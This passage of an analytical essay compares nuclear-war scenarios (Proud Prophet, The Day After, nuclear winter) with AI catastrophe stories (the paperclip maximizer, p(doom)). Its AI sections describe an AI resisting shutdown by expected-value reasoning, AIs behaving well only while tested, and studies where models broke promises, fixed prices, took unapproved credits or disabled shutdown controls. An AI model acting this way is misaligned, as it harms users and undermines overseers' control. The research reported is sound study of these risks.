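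These results cast doubt on the belief that horror alone will prevent nuclear war. They don't show that Kahn or anyone else weakened the taboo by talking about nuclear war, because they don't compare people who have heard such talk with people who haven't. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran or al-Qaeda in the earlier studies, so respondents didn't have to fear the nuclear retaliation that was central to Kahn's work. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the earlier experiments used fictitious cases without real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence "impressive, if contested" but argues that the theory behind it is too weak to explain why countries have refrained from using the bomb or to predict whether they will continue to refrain.

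In the longest comparison available, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945, but only 56% called it justified in 2015. Approving of a past attack is different from supporting a new one, but if decades of talk about limited nuclear war had steadily made Americans more comfortable with the bomb, approval would probably not have fallen so far.

### Proud Prophet

Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, officials planned for the kind of war described in the upper half of Kahn's escalation ladder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes a directive Reagan signed in May 1982 that called for "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". A critic wrote in the Cato Institute's *Reagan's Nuclear Defense Strategy* that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's programme would make such a war easier to fight.

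In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a nuclear war game called Proud Prophet, which Frank Jones describes in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. Schelling had suggested the game and led the umpires. Several hundred officers and officials took part, using real NATO doctrine and a realistic version of the American nuclear war plan. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, secretly made the main American decisions through stand-ins. They feared that if anyone knew they were involved, the other players would behave differently or the news would leak.

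In the game, the war began with a Soviet invasion and a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. When the front started to give way, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team responded in kind. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Both then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, followed by strategic strikes on military targets that also hit cities. Finally, Weinberger ordered the all-out attack that NATO doctrine prescribed. The simulated war killed about half a billion people.

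According to Bracken, the war game's chronicler, Weinberger and Vessey found many of the existing strategic ideas irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and immediately rejected them. These included using nuclear weapons early and launching missiles on warning of an attack. The players had assumed that a limited nuclear strike would persuade the Soviets to accept a ceasefire, but it had the opposite effect.

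If this is right, it is strong evidence against the charge that planning makes war more likely. The officials tried to de-escalate and learned how hard it was, which a general warning could not have taught them nearly as well. Similarly, according to a later essay in The New York Review of Books, no war game had ever "offered comfort to either side".

The course of the game is better documented than its effect on policy. The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions, removing the findings among other parts. The other evidence comes mainly from Bracken, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game, and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. Bracken and Karber were there, but they have some reason to think the game mattered. Bracken had worked under Kahn at the Hudson Institute, according to a review of *The Second Nuclear Age*,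 and may be more inclined than most to believe in the value of thinking such wars through.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", so the game can't have taught him that. The United States also kept the option of launching on warning. Weinberger and Vessey may well have changed their minds about limited nuclear strikes, but NATO was still rehearsing them five months after Proud Prophet. In the Able Archer script, NATO tries a few nuclear weapons first and then uses more when they fail.

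## The Day After and nuclear winter: vivid detail used against nuclear war

Some people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons described nuclear war as concretely as Kahn did. In February 1982 The New Yorker ran three essays by the journalist Jonathan Schell, which became the book *The Fate of the Earth*. The first essay, "A Republic of Insects and Grass", describes what a nuclear war would do to New York, the United States and the living world. Schell thought such a war might end the human species.

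Schell wrote that it would be a misrepresentation to call extinction certain, since the two sides might not use all their weapons and the damage to the atmosphere might be moderate, but just as much of one to rule it out. In an unpublished review, the social scientist Brian Martin objected that Schell kept choosing the worst interpretation, and that possibilities he had introduced, such as a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States, became implicit certainties later in the book. Kahn had also separated his figures from his doubts, by 175 pages for his casualty table, though in his case this made war look more manageable.

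### A hundred million viewers

Edward Hume used Schell's book as a source when he wrote *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, nine days after the Able Archer exercise ended, and about 100 million people watched. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, calls it the most-watched television film ever.

The characters are a farming family preparing for a wedding, a doctor in Kansas City and some airmen at a missile base. After the attack, a fireball kills the bridegroom on his way home. Farmers scoff when the government advises them to scrape off several inches of radioactive topsoil and start planting again. Squatters kill the bride's father. An airman who left his post to look for his wife loses his hair and teeth. In the last scene, the dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house while a stranger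 comforts him.

The topsoil scene was aimed at Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official who had said that Americans could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt "if there are enough shovels to go around". ABC nevertheless called the film apolitical. No character takes a position on nuclear weapons, and ABC cut a reference to the Pershing missiles that the United States was about to put in West Germany. The Pentagon insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war, so the filmmakers turned down its help. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Hume's published list of sources consisted of works by supporters of disarmament and studies that stressed how destructive a nuclear war would be, including the 1979 congressional study that had found that recovery could not be calculated.

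### Propaganda, panic and Kissinger

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, got tapes of the film before the broadcast and organised viewing parties. One boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives agreed that the film promoted the freeze, and many attacked it before seeing it. The preacher Jerry Falwell called it a "pre-emptive strike" against deterrence and demanded equal airtime. The publisher of National Review expected "ignorant public hysteria".

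ABC followed *The Day After* with a live panel discussion, in which Henry Kissinger called the film "simple-minded" and complained of making "policies by scaring ourselves to death". Kahn had defended his jokes on similar grounds, saying that people in a state of horror are not good analysts.

Viewers showed little sign of panic that night. The hotlines that counsellors had set up for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet, and one operator said people seemed to have reacted thoughtfully. Several members of the studio audience had taken notes, and one cited a scholarly argument in her question. A survey of parents the following night found that the film had not upset children very much overall, though it had upset older children more than younger ones.

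David Gergen, the White House communications director, made a better criticism. He accepted that a nuclear war would be horrible, but said the film did not address the more important question of how to prevent one. The film gave great detail about what happens after the missiles land and almost none about why anyone launched them. This kept it out of party politics but also let either side claim it. On ABC that night, Secretary of State George Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable", which he described as the basis of American policy for decades. The freeze campaigners thought it showed the need for a freeze. Shultz and the campaigners disagreed about whether new missiles would make war less likely, and the film's scenes of the aftermath could not settle that.

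### What the surveys found

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that the film did not transform Americans' views of nuclear war or of American armaments. The researchers telephoned random national samples before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new crusade against the weapons. The only surprising change was that opinion rallied towards Reagan.

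Support for a freeze also stayed the same, according to a George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites. It had little room to grow, since as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured a freeze by 1982. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one, and nothing in the film would help viewers judge whether Moscow would cheat.

People's feelings changed more than their opinions. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to help prevent a war, but were more likely to say they intended to do something against it, especially if they had watched the film.

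Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the heavy publicity reached them anyway, which is plausible. But in the days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the Pershing missiles and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in Geneva, and either event could have depressed people who had never heard of the film. The intentions may also not have led to action, because Crossen and colleagues looked for a surge of activity and didn't find one.

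Critics of the film had worried most about despair, and some evidence suggests that despair differs from ordinary worry. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes an analysis of surveys of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in politics and readier to take part in it, while those who thought annihilation likely and doubted that humanity would survive tended to be less interested. These are only correlations, and unhappy teenagers may be pessimistic about everything. Powell also found that the public's expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out.

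ABC's 1987 series *Amerika*, which had the opposite politics and depicted life in the United States under Soviet occupation, did no better at changing public opinion. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reported that in one poll before the series, 45% of Americans said their country spent too much on the military, and that 42% of viewers said so afterwards.

### Reagan's reaction

Reagan watched *The Day After* on tape in October 1983, several weeks before the public did, and later wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". In a diary entry that Mental Floss quotes, he couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti-nukes". His own reaction was that the country had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

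Some writers credit the film with much more. According to The National Interest, Reagan's biographer Edmund Morris speculated that it led Reagan to pursue the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated more than 2,500 nuclear weapons. David Craig, a television producer interviewed in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), subtitled his book about the film "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War".

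The evidence for this is thin. Reagan was already saying in 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war. Overpeck finds no immediate change in his foreign policy after the film. Reagan pressed ahead with the Pershing missiles and sped up research on missile defence. Like many other viewers, he was upset by the film and took it as support for what he already believed. The film may still have strengthened his dislike of nuclear weapons, and that could have mattered four years later, but so could a new Soviet leader and many other things.

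### From burning cities to frozen fields

Three weeks before *The Day After*, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who later sat on the panel with Kissinger, warned in the Sunday magazine *Parade* that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and cool the Earth, a danger that Kahn's tables had left out. The idea came partly from Mars, which was covered by a dust storm when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the air but left the ground dark and cold. Sagan and four colleagues, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, applied the same physics to the Earth after a nuclear war. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce enormous amounts of smoke.

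The calculation starts with the fires. The baseline case is a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power falling on urban or industrial targets. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, gives the assumptions about area, fuel and smoke, from which the totals follow:

| | Inner cities | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 12,000 km² | 230,000 km² |
| Fuel burned on each square centimetre | 10 g | 1.5 g |
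| Total fuel burned | 1.2 billion tonnes | 3.45 billion tonnes |
| Share that rises as smoke | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Smoke | 13 million tonnes | 124 million tonnes |

The two kinds of area together produce about 137 million tonnes of smoke. Sagan put the threshold for severe climate effects at around 100 million tonnes, released more or less at once.

Black soot absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground, and in the baseline case only a few per cent gets through. Many plants can barely live on that. The sooty air heats up while the land beneath it cools. Warm air above cold air resists mixing, which could keep the smoke aloft for longer. The oceans store so much heat that they cool by a few degrees at most. In the technical paper *Nuclear winter*, the five scientists calculated that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C in many wars of several thousand megatons.

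In his Parade article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) wrote that after the baseline war, temperatures on land would fall to −25 °C everywhere except narrow strips of coast. They would stay below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Crops and farm animals in the Northern Hemisphere would die, most survivors would starve, and Sagan saw "a real possibility" of human extinction.

He thought the greatest surprise was that a war of only 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, could be almost as bad if all the bombs fell on cities. This result depended heavily on the team's assumption that 3.3% of the fuel in inner cities would rise as smoke in the small war, compared with 1.1% in the baseline case.

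### Did Sagan publicise the worst case?

Critics first objected that the findings were presented to the public before the technical paper was published. The Parade article came out on 30 October 1983 and Sagan presented the findings at a scientific conference in Washington the next day, but the paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December. According to Powell, Sagan hired a public relations firm, which recruited artists to illustrate the catastrophe and arranged a satellite link with Soviet scientists. Parade also printed a box urging readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) adds that reporters just back from the American invasion of Grenada, which the military had largely kept them from covering, needed something else to write about.

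Sagan had shown the work to about a hundred scientists in April, so it had faced some scrutiny. But ordinary readers and most scientists had the conclusions for almost eight weeks before they could read the paper.

The charge that Sagan exaggerated is more serious. The team's model followed smoke up and down but not sideways. In his longer article for Foreign Affairs, Sagan wrote that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, so that temperatures would fall by 30 °C, for example, instead of 40 °C. He then left the correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that might have kept the smoke in the air longer, so not every omission made the forecast more severe. But while a margin of safety makes sense when designing a bridge, which may have to bear more than the expected load, it makes a forecast less accurate. The Parade article omitted the 30% figure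 and said that the clouds would thin out but that in many cases this would not help enough.

George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Sagan had thanked for his comments on the Foreign Affairs article, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Both remarks appear in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post. Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a Wall Street Journal article that opened with Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than others.

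By then, estimates of the cooling had fallen. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, drew on three-dimensional climate models, in which winds spread the smoke and the oceans warm the land. These models produced much less cooling, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

Sagan's team, including Turco and Toon, answered in 1990 with *Climate and Smoke*. They reported that three-dimensional models now gave an average summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C over land in northern mid-latitudes, and up to 35 °C in some places. They acknowledged that some early estimates of the fuel in cities had been two or three times too high, but they now expected fires to produce several times more soot than they had assumed in 1983, and rain to remove less of it right away. They concluded that these corrections largely cancelled out.

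Turco and colleagues understate how much the forecast changed for the public. They describe the 1983 forecast as an average cooling over land of 10 to 25 °C, with 30 to 35 °C in continental interiors. But Parade's readers had heard about a fall to −25 °C almost everywhere on land, with no milder average. Seitz was also wrong to dismiss the theory, because the milder estimates weakened the case for extinction much more than the case for famine. A summer 10 to 20 °C colder than usual would still be a disaster. Sagan wrote in 1983 that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would by itself wipe out wheat and corn production in the United States.

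The exact figures mattered because Sagan, like Kahn, based a policy on them. He wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level at which a war could trigger nuclear winter. Any error in that threshold would also affect his estimate of how many weapons a country could safely keep.

### What scientists still don't know

In 2021 Congress asked for a new review. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) doesn't say how cold the world would get. The committee ran no climate models of its own, and it excluded radioactive fallout because that was outside its remit.

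The committee found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which today's arsenals could no longer supply. Some had also assumed that a country would fire everything it had, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions, compared with 10,400 in Sagan's baseline. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that the advice at a public presentation of the report was to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

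The committee found some of the greatest uncertainty in the fires, an early step in the calculation. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, and the cities that burned in the Second World War may be a poor guide because building materials have changed. The height of the smoke matters greatly because rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Existing models are often too crude to predict how high smoke from a burning city would rise. The last step, how farmers, markets and governments would react, is similarly uncertain.

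These doubts add up along the chain, but a doubtful figure for soot could be too high or too low, whereas an extra step in a story can only make the story less probable. The report therefore supports neither Seitz's view that nuclear winter is finished nor the continued use of the −25 °C figure. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

### A House of Dynamite and the coin toss

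Another nuclear film caused a dispute the same autumn, and this time critics could attack a particular number. Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is about a single nuclear missile headed for Chicago. *The Day After* had shown farmers and doctors after an attack, but Bigelow's film mostly follows officials in the half hour or so before the missile lands. American interceptors miss it. When the secretary of defense learns the odds of an interceptor hitting the missile, he asks whether $50 billion has bought the country a coin toss.

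The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real interceptors, responded with an internal memo dated 16 October. According to The Japan Times (2025), the memo was meant to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" if the film came up in conversation. TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists 'A House of Dynamite' Nuclear Attack Is 'Vastly Different'* quotes the memo's main claim, that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade".

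Senator Edward Markey accused the Pentagon of dishonesty. His letter to the defense secretary cited an American Physical Society count in which the interceptors had hit their targets in 55% of 20 tests since 1999 (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Screenwriter Noah Oppenheim also stood by the film's figure, according to Particle.news.

Both numbers can be correct. The agency has carried out only about four interception tests since 2014, and all of them succeeded. A system that works 55% of the time would pass four tests in a row about 9% of the time:

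0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.09

Four successes are some evidence that the interceptors have improved, but not nearly enough to show that they always work. The coin toss is also a simplification, because the United States can fire more than one interceptor. If each has a 55% chance of a hit and they fail independently, two give about an 80% chance, though the second adds much less if they share a design fault.

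Neither figure is much of a guide to how the system would perform in a real attack. Markey complained that the agency tests against known targets, with perfectly timed launches and no realistic decoys. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Bloomberg that the single missile in the film was "arguably about as easy as they come", and that a robust defence should be designed for several missiles, credible decoys and attacks on the defence system itself. Markey asked the Pentagon for the full test record and the data behind the 100% claim by 15 November.

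## The paperclip maximizer

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, an AI turns the Earth, and everyone on it, into paperclips. The story has no dates, no casualty figures and hardly any plot. Kahn's critics objected to how much he described, while people who dislike the paperclip story mostly complain that it is ridiculous.

### Where the paperclips came from

The earliest known public mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He described the kind of hostile AI that worried him as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", without explaining the image. He believes he had used it before, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the older message.

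That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom took a paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), to a conference in Germany. He promised only "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". To show that an AI need not have humanlike motives, he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers produce such an AI by making a big mistake in its goal system. Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from other dangerous technologies.

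His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the example famous and put the AI in charge of a factory. Bostrom also considered the obvious fix of asking for a fixed number of paperclips, such as a million. An AI that reasons in probabilities is never completely certain that it has made a million, so it can always use more resources to count them again.

### Why paperclips would be fatal

The example combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant system could have a worthless aim. Instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith relied on, is the idea that almost any aim gives a system reasons to seek power.

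Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Suppose it has made 1 million, expects to make another billion if it keeps running, and learns that its operators are about to shut it down. If it complies, the total stays at 1 million. If it resists with only a 1% chance of success, and failure leaves it no worse off than complying, the expected total is

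1 million + 0.01 × 1 billion = 11 million

So it resists, and it would resist even if the odds were far worse, because it values only paperclips. It would also refuse to let anyone change its goal to staples, since that would mean fewer paperclips. In Yudkowsky's account, people are in danger simply because they are made of atoms it can use for something else.

Bostrom originally used the point about goals to reassure his readers. He argued that an AI that starts out friendly will not deliberately make itself unfriendly, for the same reason that the paperclip AI keeps its goal of making paperclips. But he limited the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal. He thought it need not apply to humans, who have competing desires and may have no top goal. Whether it applies to an AI therefore depends on how that AI works.

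Philosophers have also questioned how strong the pull towards power is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards seeking power, but not certain to seek it. Gallow still finds biases towards preserving one's desires and keeping one's options open. A bias is much weaker than the certainty in the popular story, though it would be enough to worry about in a very powerful system.

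### The failure Yudkowsky meant

Most people who know the story think it is about an AI that obeys an order too literally. Yudkowsky has complained about this for years, and in 2022 he called the popular lesson "false and not valuable". In the version he says he intended, researchers try to teach an AI something sensible, such as following human orders safely, and it seems to learn. But the training has left it with a different goal, one they never chose and can't see. When the AI becomes powerful enough to pursue that goal fully, the arrangement of matter that best satisfies the goal happens to be a molecule shaped like a paperclip.

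AI researchers call a badly specified goal an outer alignment failure, and a goal the system picks up by itself in training an inner alignment failure. Inner alignment failures have happened on a small scale. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward in training.

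Editors of the LessWrong forum's wiki renamed their entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* to separate the two ideas, but the new name has not caught on. The historical record only partly supports Yudkowsky. His 2003 message is too short to show which failure he had in mind. Bostrom blamed the programmers' design in his paper, and set the scenario in a factory in his book. Journalists who wrote about an overzealous factory AI were often repeating Bostrom's version.

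Yudkowsky is right that the difference matters. The factory version suggests that the problem is a careless order, which someone could fix by wording it better, but better wording does nothing about a goal that emerged in training. Some of his defenders overstate this point. A LessWrong post, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, says nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips "and get anything other than a massacre", but people ask AI systems for ten of something every day and usually get ten.

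### A game, a boogeyman and a joke

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, which 450,000 people played in its first eleven days, most of them to the end. The player takes the role of the AI and at first makes one paperclip per click. Later the player automates production, buys out competitors, placates the AI's supervisors with cash and releases the drones that take over the Earth. The game ends when the player has turned all the matter in the universe into about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

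Lantz said that an addictive game shows people what it is like to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". This is a good reply to anyone who can't imagine a clever being caring about paperclips, since the players know the paperclips are worthless and keep clicking anyway. The game also includes something like the failure Yudkowsky meant, because some of the AI's self-copying probes drift away from its goal and threaten the AI. But the game was also fun, and one reviewer, a little embarrassed at having enjoyed it so much, couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say.

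Two months later, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang turned this kind of story against the people who told it. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) used Elon Musk's version, in which the AI's task is to pick strawberries. He argued that technology companies are the ones that really pursue a goal with such single-minded focus and no thought for the damage. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

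The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that such plants will never exist. His reply is correct as far as it goes, since Chiang's account of why entrepreneurs fear AI doesn't show that they are wrong, just as Raskin's account of who paid the nuclear strategists didn't refute them. Bostrom had also explained in 2003 that he didn't count corporations as superintelligences because they are poorly integrated and do much worse than a single person at many things.

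But Chiang's comparison supports the argument he was mocking. A company can employ thousands of intelligent people who understand the harm it does, and still keep doing it because it is profitable. Understanding a harm is therefore not enough to prevent it in companies, and perhaps not in machines either.

Journalists used the paperclips as a quick way to say that a fear was silly, or at least sounded silly. An Economist article, reposted by Innovation Toronto as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, calls the scenario "apparently silly" but grants that it has a serious point. In Scientific American in 2017, Michael Shermer used it to dismiss the danger, arguing that an AI could want to turn the world into paperclips only if it had emotions. This reads "want" too literally. A chess program picks the moves most likely to win without needing to feel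 anything about winning.

### Would it be too clever to be so stupid?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known objection in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), excerpted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. Pinker calls the paperclip story and others like it "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and an AI that can rearrange matter at will but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence itself. Elsewhere, he calls a system that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else "artificially stupid", in a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*.

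This is a strong objection to the factory story, at least if the AI makes paperclips because it has misunderstood its orders. It doesn't apply to an AI that understands what its makers wanted but is indifferent to it. A few paragraphs earlier, Pinker himself argues that a clever machine needn't want to conquer anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, being smart doesn't make a machine want what its makers wanted.

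Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer, because engineers do test their products, and most unwanted goals would presumably show up before they became dangerous. The usual reply is that a capable AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. His assurance that an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation is less convincing now that companies routinely give AI agents access to their code, files and accounts.

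### Tests on language models

Today's language models have largely settled the question of understanding in Pinker's favour. They don't take a phrase like "grab the waiter" literally. But a model can understand a request and still carry it out badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with $8,017, while its closest rival earned $5,478. Claude promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It also agreed with a competitor to fix the price of bottled water. The customers were imaginary, and a person playing a business game might do the same, so this is weak evidence of how Claude would run a real shop. Still, its behaviour fits the factory story, except that Claude didn't misunderstand what it was asked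 to do.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid such artificial pressure by giving ten models seven realistic office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Each model did every task in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

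When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 runs out of 210, compared with 37 when the procedure was blocked. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 covered a 500-credit shortfall by transferring credits from another team without approval, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and about 0.5% if it didn't.

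That last result supports the basic idea of instrumental convergence, that a system will do things it was never asked to do because they serve its goal. It also counts against the view that only a misunderstanding could cause trouble, since in most of the 86 cases the model had opened the relevant rules before acting. But the models were pursuing goals that people had assigned, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They also warn that ambiguous instructions explain much of the high rate at which models sabotaged their own shutdown in some earlier experiments.

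Another study used a test named after the paperclip maximizer. Yufei He and colleagues had written its 76 prompts in 2025 to see whether a model's answers would include plans such as evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) put these prompts to 16 versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. In the last phase, reinforcement learning, the developers had rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, for instance in mathematics and coding. If optimising hard for a goal makes a model more inclined to seek power, the number of such plans should grow during this phase.

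| Stage of training | Answers with such plans, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 (25%) |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 29 (38%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22%) |
| Finished model | 9 (12%) |

The number rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting value. The peak is the least certain part, because an AI model judged the answers and a second AI judge agreed with it on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% for the finished model. Some prompts also invite troubling answers. In one, the model is organising a conference that climate sceptics plan to attend, and is asked for its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

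The final drop is still evidence against the view that training towards *any* goal will produce power-seeking. It is weaker evidence against the original argument, which was about systems far more capable than this one. Alparslan and colleagues point out that getting a mathematics problem right gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone, and they warn against treating the result as proof of safety. The prompts also show only what a model writes, not what it would do.

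### What the cartoon gains and loses

People still remember the paperclips after more than twenty years, which is unusual for a philosophical example. The wiki entry explains that paperclips suited the purpose because hardly anyone would build such an AI and nobody has strong feelings about them. An AI that killed everyone to eliminate cancer would make the same point, but some readers would start thinking about cancer. Unlike realistic scenarios such as *AI 2027*, the paperclip example also has no company or date to argue about.

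The paperclip maximizer has made warnings about AI less credible. Kahn had a similar problem with his doomsday machine, which many people came to believe he wanted. Few people think AI researchers want a paperclip maximizer, but many think the researchers literally fear one, and can dismiss that fear without considering the argument.

The example also draws attention to the paperclips rather than to the more important assumption that the AI has a single aim. The argument would be the same with staples, so it doesn't matter that paperclips are silly. Changing the goal from "as many as possible" to "a million" would make slightly more difference, though Bostrom had an answer to that. But if the AI had many loosely held aims, and cared somewhat about finishing its task, following the rules and not upsetting anyone, it would no longer follow that it would consume the Earth. Someone who still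 expected a catastrophe would have to explain how one of those aims would come to override the rest.

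## P(doom): putting a number on human extinction

P(doom) uses the mathematical notation for probability, in which P(rain) is the chance of rain. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, and for years it remained shorthand among people who already worried about AI. In *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, Crouse (2025) says people once considered the phrase a dark joke.

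The question reached officials in 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4. At a White House press conference, a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The press secretary couldn't suppress her laughter, as Krueger (2023) recounts in *Facing AI extinction*. Interviewers soon began asking executives and regulators for their p(doom). Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15%, which she considered techno-optimistic. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that p(doom) had become a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

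The AI scientist Yann LeCun has put his P(doom) below 0.01%, and Elon Musk has said his is around 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%.

### Different questions with the same name

Some of this variation comes from people answering different questions. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) points out that the term can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds a superintelligence. Some people also use "doom" to mean only that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

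Imagine two researchers, Ana and Ben, who agree about everything. Both think there is a 40% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2100. If someone does, they see a 30% chance that humans soon lose control of it for good, and they expect one in three such losses of control to kill everyone. Their shared beliefs give six different values for p(doom):

| | By 2040 | By 2100 | Assuming someone builds superintelligence |
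|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| Extinction | 4% | 8% | 10% |

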